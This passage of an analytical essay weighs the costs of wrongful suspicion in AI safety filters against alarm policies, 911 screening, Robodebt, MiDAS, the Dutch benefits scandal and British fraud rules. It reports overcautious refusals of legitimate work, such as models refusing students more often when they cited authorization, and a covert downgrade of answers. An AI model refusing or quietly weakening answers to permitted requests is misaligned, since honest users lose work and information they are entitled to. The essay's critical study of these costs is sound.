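Seattle adopted a similar policy in October 2024. In a letter printed in KIRO 7's *Soon, Seattle Police won't respond to alarm calls without evidence* (2024), the interim police chief, Sue Rahr, wrote that police had too few officers to give priority to calls with "a very low probability" of crime. Of the roughly 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, police had linked fewer than 4% to a crime. That could still be up to 500 crimes a year, so the policy is reasonable only if officers do more good elsewhere or owners can get alarms verified quickly.

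Seattle's officers still respond to panic alarms without further evidence, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. Panic alarms can be false too, and in Salt Lake City they made up much of the false alarms that remained after 2000. But a person sets off a panic alarm deliberately, and someone could die if police ignore a real one. Seattle asks for less proof when W is higher, which is consistent with the threshold formula.

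### Reasonable precautions for AI models

By Hand's test, a developer should take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Asking users why they want something is a small burden, but their answers rarely provide enough evidence to decide the most dangerous requests. In the earlier example, 9% of flagged requests were malicious and the threshold was 0.1%. An explanation would have to be about 95 times as common among honest users as among attackers to bring a request below that threshold. No explanation is likely to be that informative, because attackers can also type a plausible story. Trusted access is more useful here because it relies on evidence that is harder to fake.

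Asking for an explanation works better when the stakes are lower. If helping an attacker would add only $2,000 of harm, the threshold for withholding help is about 5%, and an explanation twice as common among honest users would be enough to justify helping. The developer should treat such an explanation as mild evidence of honesty. The models that refused students more often when the students mentioned their authorization did the opposite.

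Partial help can reduce both the harm of refusing honest users and the harm of helping malicious ones. Suppose an honest user loses $100 if refused, while a general answer cuts that loss to $20 but lets an attacker do $500 of added harm. If a request has a 9% chance of being malicious, the expected loss is about $91 from refusing and about $63 from giving the general answer. Falling back to a weaker model works the same way. In both cases, the service needs to tell the user that the answer is not the full one.

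Basic safety information should go to everyone, including people the developer strongly suspects. Telling someone to call poison control would barely help a poisoner but could save a child. When G is close to zero and W is very large, the threshold approaches 100%, so even near-certainty of malice would not justify withholding this information. A developer could put emergency advice and phone numbers in the block notice, so that users would see them even when no model is allowed to answer.

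Telling users about a refusal also takes little effort, and it reduces W because they can then look elsewhere. Emergency callers value the same kind of information. All twelve participants in Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues' design workshops rated live updates on an ambulance's progress as very useful. Notices do help attackers test a safeguard, as Anthropic argued when it defended its covert downgrade. A developer can limit this by saying that it has withheld something without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

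Workshop participants also wanted a trained person to check any AI system that sorts 911 calls. One worried that a machine might misjudge someone who "sounds calm but is actually having a heart attack". Human review is practical for a 911 center but not for every flag on a popular chatbot. At the error rates in the example, a service with a billion requests a day would flag almost 11 million of them. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 228,000 full-time reviewers, who would read many private conversations. The company should reserve human review for the decisions that can do the most damage, such as suspending an account or reporting someone to the police, and for appeals from people it has flagged repeatedly.

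Flags should expire because old suspicions become less reliable, as Seattle learned from William Yurek's death. British police apply the same idea to alarms. Under guidance quoted by Devon and Cornwall Police, police stop responding to an alarm after three false calls in twelve months. In Northern Ireland, PSNI's *Appendix F* (2023) requires the owner of a modern system to find the cause, fix it and go 90 days without another confirmed false alarm before the response is restored. The withdrawal covers only the part of the system that caused the false alarms, so police still respond to the panic button if a burglar sensor is faulty.

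AI developers could copy that last rule by not letting flags for toxicology questions slow down someone's work on a spreadsheet. But the 90-day rule would need changing, because a toxicologist cannot stop asking about toxins the way a shop owner can replace a faulty sensor. Once a reviewer has confirmed that her work is legitimate, the developer should stop counting similar questions against her.

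## Who pays when suspicion is wrong, and who should?

A service that takes every reasonable precaution will still turn away some honest people, and at present those people usually bear the losses themselves. When immunity protects a dispatcher, the caller's family bears the loss, perhaps with help from an insurer. Taxpayers pay only when a city loses or settles a lawsuit, as Seattle did with William Yurek's family. Yet taxpayers benefit when dispatchers screen out hoaxes, because a city that makes fewer wasted trips needs fewer ambulances. The city keeps these savings while the people it wrongly turns away bear the losses, an arrangement Judge Keating called false bookkeeping.

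### What blocked AI users pay

Some AI users also pay for requests that the developer blocks. Under the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API customers paid nothing if a classifier blocked a request before the model had written anything, and the request did not count toward the limit on how much they could send. By September, Anthropic had changed both rules. It now charges for these early blocks if the classifier flagged the request as possible dangerous biology, help with building a competing model, or an attempt to extract Claude's internal reasoning. Early blocks for cybersecurity are still free, but every blocked request now counts toward the limit.

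Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who tries ten thousand wordings now has to pay for each one. According to its help center, Anthropic chose these categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates. But it doesn't count a block as a false positive when an honest user's question falls within a subject it meant to block, so a low rate does not show that most of the people it charges are attackers. The charge is also the same for everyone, so a well-funded attacker can afford it more easily than a graduate student can.

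If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the question and for the unfinished answer, which Anthropic advises throwing away. A customer who uses fallback, which sends the request to a second model, also pays for that model's answer. Models store a copy of a long conversation so that each new message is cheaper to process, and the second model has to make its own copy. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that a credit covers this extra cost, but customers who write their own retry software must claim it within five minutes. They get no credit for requests sent in batches or blocked by the small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

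Other developers offer users little more. OpenAI's standard consumer terms make payments non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, and appear to make no exception for blocked answers. In a post titled *Issue* on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 3 Pro stopped unsafe prompts without charge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a refusal and Google charges for all of it, including hidden safety instructions that Google adds to the prompt. This is one customer's account, not a statement of Google's policy.

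These charges are usually small compared with the time a blocked user loses. Trusted access can save that time, but honest applicants must then spend time and money proving who they are.

### Michigan's fraud software

Governments have wrongly suspected people on a much larger scale, and the mistakes can take a long time to correct. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that looked for unemployment benefit fraud by comparing what claimants had reported with their employers' records. Employers often reported earnings by quarter, and the software could spread these evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in July and claimed benefits in September would then seem to have hidden wages.

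The system sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account that they stopped checking once they had found work. If they did not answer within ten days, it could record them as having committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions from the system's first two years and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Human review seems to have helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But the 44% error rate suggests that many staff trusted the software too much.

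Three people who had received benefits sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in 2015, alleging that it had taken their property without due process. One of them, Karl Williams, lost his claim because he filed too late, as the Michigan Court of Appeals recounted. Seven years after the lawsuit began, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can recover damages when the state violates their rights under Michigan's constitution. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, governmental immunity is no defense, but there are two exceptions, for rights that the constitution leaves another branch of government to enforce and for cases where another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

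Bauserman was therefore in a better position than Robert Turner's family, who had to prove that Detroit's 911 operators were grossly negligent in failing to send help. Bauserman's complaint was that the state had taken his money. He also benefited from living in Michigan. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that in the same year the U.S. Supreme Court all but ended similar claims for damages under the federal Constitution.

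Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers were affected. Michigan settled that autumn for $20 million, after refunding about $21 million it had wrongly collected. Split equally among 40,000 people, the settlement would have been $500 each, though many of them did not qualify. Some waited about ten years for the money.

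### Robodebt

Australia's government used a similar shortcut from 2015 to 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and then claimed benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. The calculation would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 of income. The agency asked people like her to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and demanded repayment if they could not.

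In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. By then it had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people on that basis. Every debt based only on averaging was therefore unlawful, but some of these people may still have owed the government money. The error rate is therefore hard to compare with Michigan's, where the agency went back and checked for fraud.

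In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay a further A$112 million, according to The Conversation. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that the agency calculated the further payments much like interest, so they did not reflect other harms. Some people had gone hungry, and families linked several suicides to the debts. SBS reported that a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later uncovered information that nobody had considered in the first settlement. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case in 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral".

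The Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants would share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. One of them is Katherine Prygodicz, who led the lawsuit after the government twice pursued her for more than A$14,000. People who did not register get nothing, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) had warned. That may exclude many of the people the debts harmed most, since someone who has moved often or learned to dread letters from the agency could easily miss the deadline.

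According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The government is also paying A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the settlement. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the government also had to propose new laws to stop its own tax and benefits rules from taking back part of the compensation.

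### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch tax officials used an algorithm to find parents cheating on childcare benefits, and it led them to accuse thousands of innocent people, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). Officials could demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Families fell into debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a finance ministry letter to parliament, lists the signs of bias that officials now look for in old files, including stopping a benefit without considering the individual case, demanding too many documents, failing to ask for a missing one, and refusing a claim over the slightest irregularity.

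In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, expecting a few thousand. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and officials had recognized 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Damages are 25% of the sum the parent wrongly lost, plus €500 for each half year the problem lasted. Every victim gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. These numbers don't give an error rate for the accusations, because some of the people the tax authority accused didn't apply.

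The compensation scheme at first rejected some real victims, and it paid some people who were not victims. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house, shows that 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognized victims, failed a quick first check and then qualified after a full review. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 people had received compensation without being victims. Officials had chosen to believe parents who said the tax authority had stopped their benefits without writing to them first, although the authority kept records of its letters.

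The ministry rejects NRC's conclusion, arguing that the records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how the parent replied or how officials treated the reply. That is a fair point about any one family. But government auditors considered the records accurate, and the ministry refuses to reassess the cases, so nobody can say how many payments were mistaken. If NRC is right, the mistaken payments cost at least €600 million. That would be more than a third of the €1.7 billion the scheme had paid in basic compensation by the end of 2025, but less than a tenth of the €6.9 billion the whole operation had cost. Spending beyond basic compensation went on things such as clearing debts, supporting families and running the scheme.

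Many victims are still waiting. The compensation agency missed almost four in five of the 17,937 court-ordered deadlines for deciding cases. More than 20,000 parents have claimed for losses beyond the basic payment. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling most of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete 675.

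The number of claims may also grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully toward one victim's children because it could have foreseen that years of demands for money would harm them (Van Arendonk, 2026, in *Rechter oordeelt*). Three members of parliament have since questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

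All three governments saved effort by making the accused person supply the missing evidence, then spent years and far more effort working out whom they had harmed. An AI user who gets a refusal loses much less than a Dutch family did, and the company has not seized anyone's wages. But a slow remedy is even less useful when the loss is small, because nobody will spend seven years in court over a lost afternoon.

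### Payment fraud in Britain

British banks usually repay fraud victims much faster, because a rule sets in advance who bears the loss. Before this rule, negligence law gave victims little help. In 2018 a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had owed her no duty to question a payment she had ordered herself.

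Parliament chose a different approach for domestic payments. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. Very small businesses and small charities can claim too. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, though it can pause that deadline while it investigates. The bank that received the money then reimburses the victim's bank for half. A victim doesn't have to prove that either bank was careless.

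The even split gives both banks a reason to prevent fraud. The sending bank can question its customer, while the receiving bank can notice that a new account is collecting money from strangers. Social media companies pay nothing under this rule, although many of these frauds begin with an advertisement or message on their platforms.

Banks must reimburse no more than £85,000 per claim, and they can deduct up to £100. The regulator had first planned a limit of £415,000 but estimated that the lower one would still cover more than 99% of claims. The rule excludes payments abroad, so Philipp would have lost her money under it too. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but the negligence exception does not apply to someone whose circumstances made them especially vulnerable to the fraudster.

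In the scheme's first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in claims the rule covered, or about £112 million. Banks returned roughly two-thirds of losses in 2023 under an earlier voluntary code, though the two figures cover different sets of payments. The evidence that the rule prevents fraud is weaker. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier but about 12% more money lost.

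Since October 30, 2024, banks have also had more time to check suspicious payments. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding its customer can hold a payment for up to four business days. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it. If the payment turns out to be genuine, the bank must cover any interest and charges that the delay caused. A home buyer whose deposit arrives late could recover a late fee, for example. But if the seller accepts another offer, the buyer would have to win a complaint or lawsuit to recover anything for losing the house.

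The British rules therefore make it much more expensive for a bank to let a fraudulent payment through than to hold an honest one. Suppose a suspicious payment of £10,000 would cost the sending bank £5,000 if it proved fraudulent, while holding an honest one would cost the bank £10 and the customer £200. By the threshold formula, a bank that counted only its own losses would hold any payment with more than a 0.2% chance of fraud. If it counted everyone's losses, it would hold a payment only when the chance was above about 2%. The requirement of reasonable grounds and the risk of annoying customers limit this imbalance somewhat. Lawmakers would create the same imbalance if they made AI developers pay for misuse but not for wrongful refusals.

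### Four views of who should pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to make whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it, which gives them a reason to avoid it. When a classifier wrongly blocks a request, that is usually the developer, because only the developer can test and adjust the classifier.

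The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged 999 genuine requests, and each mistake cost the user $100. Suppose the developer could prevent 899 of those mistakes by spending $40,000. Users would save $89,900, so the money would be well spent. But a developer that pays nothing for mistakes has no direct financial reason to spend it. The improvement would pay for itself only if the developer had to pay at least about $45 for each mistake.

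Calabresi's test does not always place the loss on the developer. If a toxicologist could verify her identity in ten minutes and avoid hundreds of blocked requests, she might be the one who can prevent the loss most easily. The same reasoning might favor putting the loss on a 911 caller who could easily have answered a question but hung up, though it would be absurd to apply it to a caller too ill to speak.

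Others would put the loss on whoever profits from the activity. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of California made this kind of argument in the case of a waitress whose hand was cut when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded. He thought an injury could overwhelm one person, while a manufacturer could insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. Anthropic used a filter that it knew was too broad, which let it release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, and earn money during that time. On Traynor's view, it should pay for at least some of the losses that the early release caused. The argument has less force against a fire brigade, which earns nothing from answering calls.

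American law has traditionally left a loss where it falls unless someone else was at fault. Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this rule in *The Common Law* (1881), partly because he saw no benefit in moving a loss from one blameless person to another at public expense. The rule protects a developer that chose a sensible threshold and tested it well. But screening predictably harms innocent people even when everyone is careful. The toxicologist isn't at fault either, and unlike the developer, she had no say in the threshold.

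She might therefore ask the public to pay, since it gains if the filter stops an attack. Governments do not consistently accept this argument. In 2015 police in Colorado wrecked Leo Lech's house with explosives and an armored vehicle while trying to catch an armed shoplifter who had hidden there. The public benefited from the arrest, but a federal appeals court held that the government didn't owe Lech compensation. Congress has been more generous to people injured by childhood vaccines. Since the late 1980s, a tax on the vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, has funded compensation, and claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless.

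If the public paid for every wrongful refusal, though, developers would have even less reason to avoid them. Public money is easiest to justify when a government ordered the safeguard. Anthropic widened its cybersecurity filter after the US government imposed export controls, so programmers whose work the filter interrupted could reasonably blame both the company and the government.

### Options for AI developers

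The simplest remedy is a refund. It would help paying customers, especially those who send long documents, and would stop developers from earning money on answers they refuse to give. But it would do little to improve the filters. If the 999 users in the example each got a dollar back, the developer would save only $899 in refunds by spending $40,000 on a better classifier. Free blocked requests would also let attackers test a safeguard as often as they liked, which is Anthropic's objection. A developer could mostly prevent this by charging for blocked requests only after an account had passed a monthly allowance, and by exempting people whose work it had verified from those charges. An attacker could open many accounts to get more allowances, but that takes effort and leaves a pattern the developer can look for.

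Courts or legislators could instead make developers liable for careless flags. Liability would mainly help those with large losses, such as a software firm that loses all access because of one customer. It would give developers a reason to test their filters on the people who use them and to correct known mistakes promptly. But they might also withdraw from sensitive subjects, as Craigslist did with personal advertisements, unless the law treated an unnecessarily broad ban as careless too. Bauserman's seven-year wait suggests that few people with ordinary losses would bother to sue. A wrongdoer might, because a lawsuit can force a company to disclose how its classifier works. Judges would need to keep those details confidential and make claimants prove they had an honest purpose.

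A no-fault fund would spare users from having to prove that a developer was at fault. Developers could pay into it, and anyone whose genuine request was blocked could claim for a proven loss. If the levy were based on revenue, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Basing it on the number of genuine requests each company blocked would reward accuracy, but it would also reward companies for not looking for their mistakes, so outsiders would have to measure them.

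The fund would be easy to abuse if it paid a fixed sum for each block. People could fill harmless questions with alarming words to collect the money, and attackers could claim to be students. The Dutch scheme shows how hard it is to be generous to honest claimants without also paying others, and its €30,000 minimum made false claims very attractive. A fund for AI users should therefore cover only serious, documented harm, such as an injury or a business that failed during a mistaken suspension. It might have few claims at first, since researchers have not yet documented an injury from a wrongful block.

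Either developers or the businesses that use their models could buy insurance against wrongful blocks. A developer could insure itself against claims by blocked users, and the insurer might demand good testing before offering a low premium. Developers would need this insurance only if they were liable for those claims. Alternatively, a business could insure its income against losing access to a model, as businesses do against fires and power failures. This would help firms that can predict their losses, but a toxicology laboratory would pay more than a bakery because developers block it more often, so the innocent people who already bear most of the burden would pay extra to protect themselves from it.

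Insured companies may also take less care. Generous cover gives a developer less reason to narrow its filter and a business less reason to keep a second model ready. A dishonest customer could provoke a suspension to claim for lost income. Insurers already deal with this kind of fraud in arson cases, and would probably make customers bear the first few days of any loss and refuse to pay if the suspension was justified.

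Legislators could also protect developers from lawsuits over honest mistakes, provided they tell users when they have blocked or weakened an answer, give a reason and review appeals promptly. American copyright law already has a similar bargain. A website that removes a user's video after a copyright complaint is protected from a lawsuit by that user, but it has to tell the user. If the user formally objects, the website generally has to restore the video within 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court.

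Most blocked users would gain more from this than from a right to sue, because they would quickly learn that they needed to find help elsewhere. Developers would be certain of their legal position. They would also have a strong reason never to repeat the covert downgrade of June 2026, since they would lose their protection if they hid a safeguard. Anthropic already meets part of the condition. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, it promised that its API would give a reason for each flagged request and told users, "You will see this every time it happens."

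Attackers could use the notices to test a safeguard, though they would learn less from notices that name only the general subject, as Anthropic's do. They could also lie in their appeals, so a reviewer could ask for evidence that is hard to invent, such as confirmation from an employer, before restoring access to the most dangerous subjects. That would be far too much to ask of someone appealing a mistaken block on an ordinary question.

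An appeal is of little use if the company can ignore it. Dutch parents had the right to a decision by a fixed date, and courts ordered penalty payments when the agency was late. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive, because the agency could not process so many claims on time. A developer that blocks millions of requests could fall behind in the same way, so its immunity should depend on answering appeals on time as well as offering them. The developer could keep the number of appeals manageable by blocking fewer honest people.
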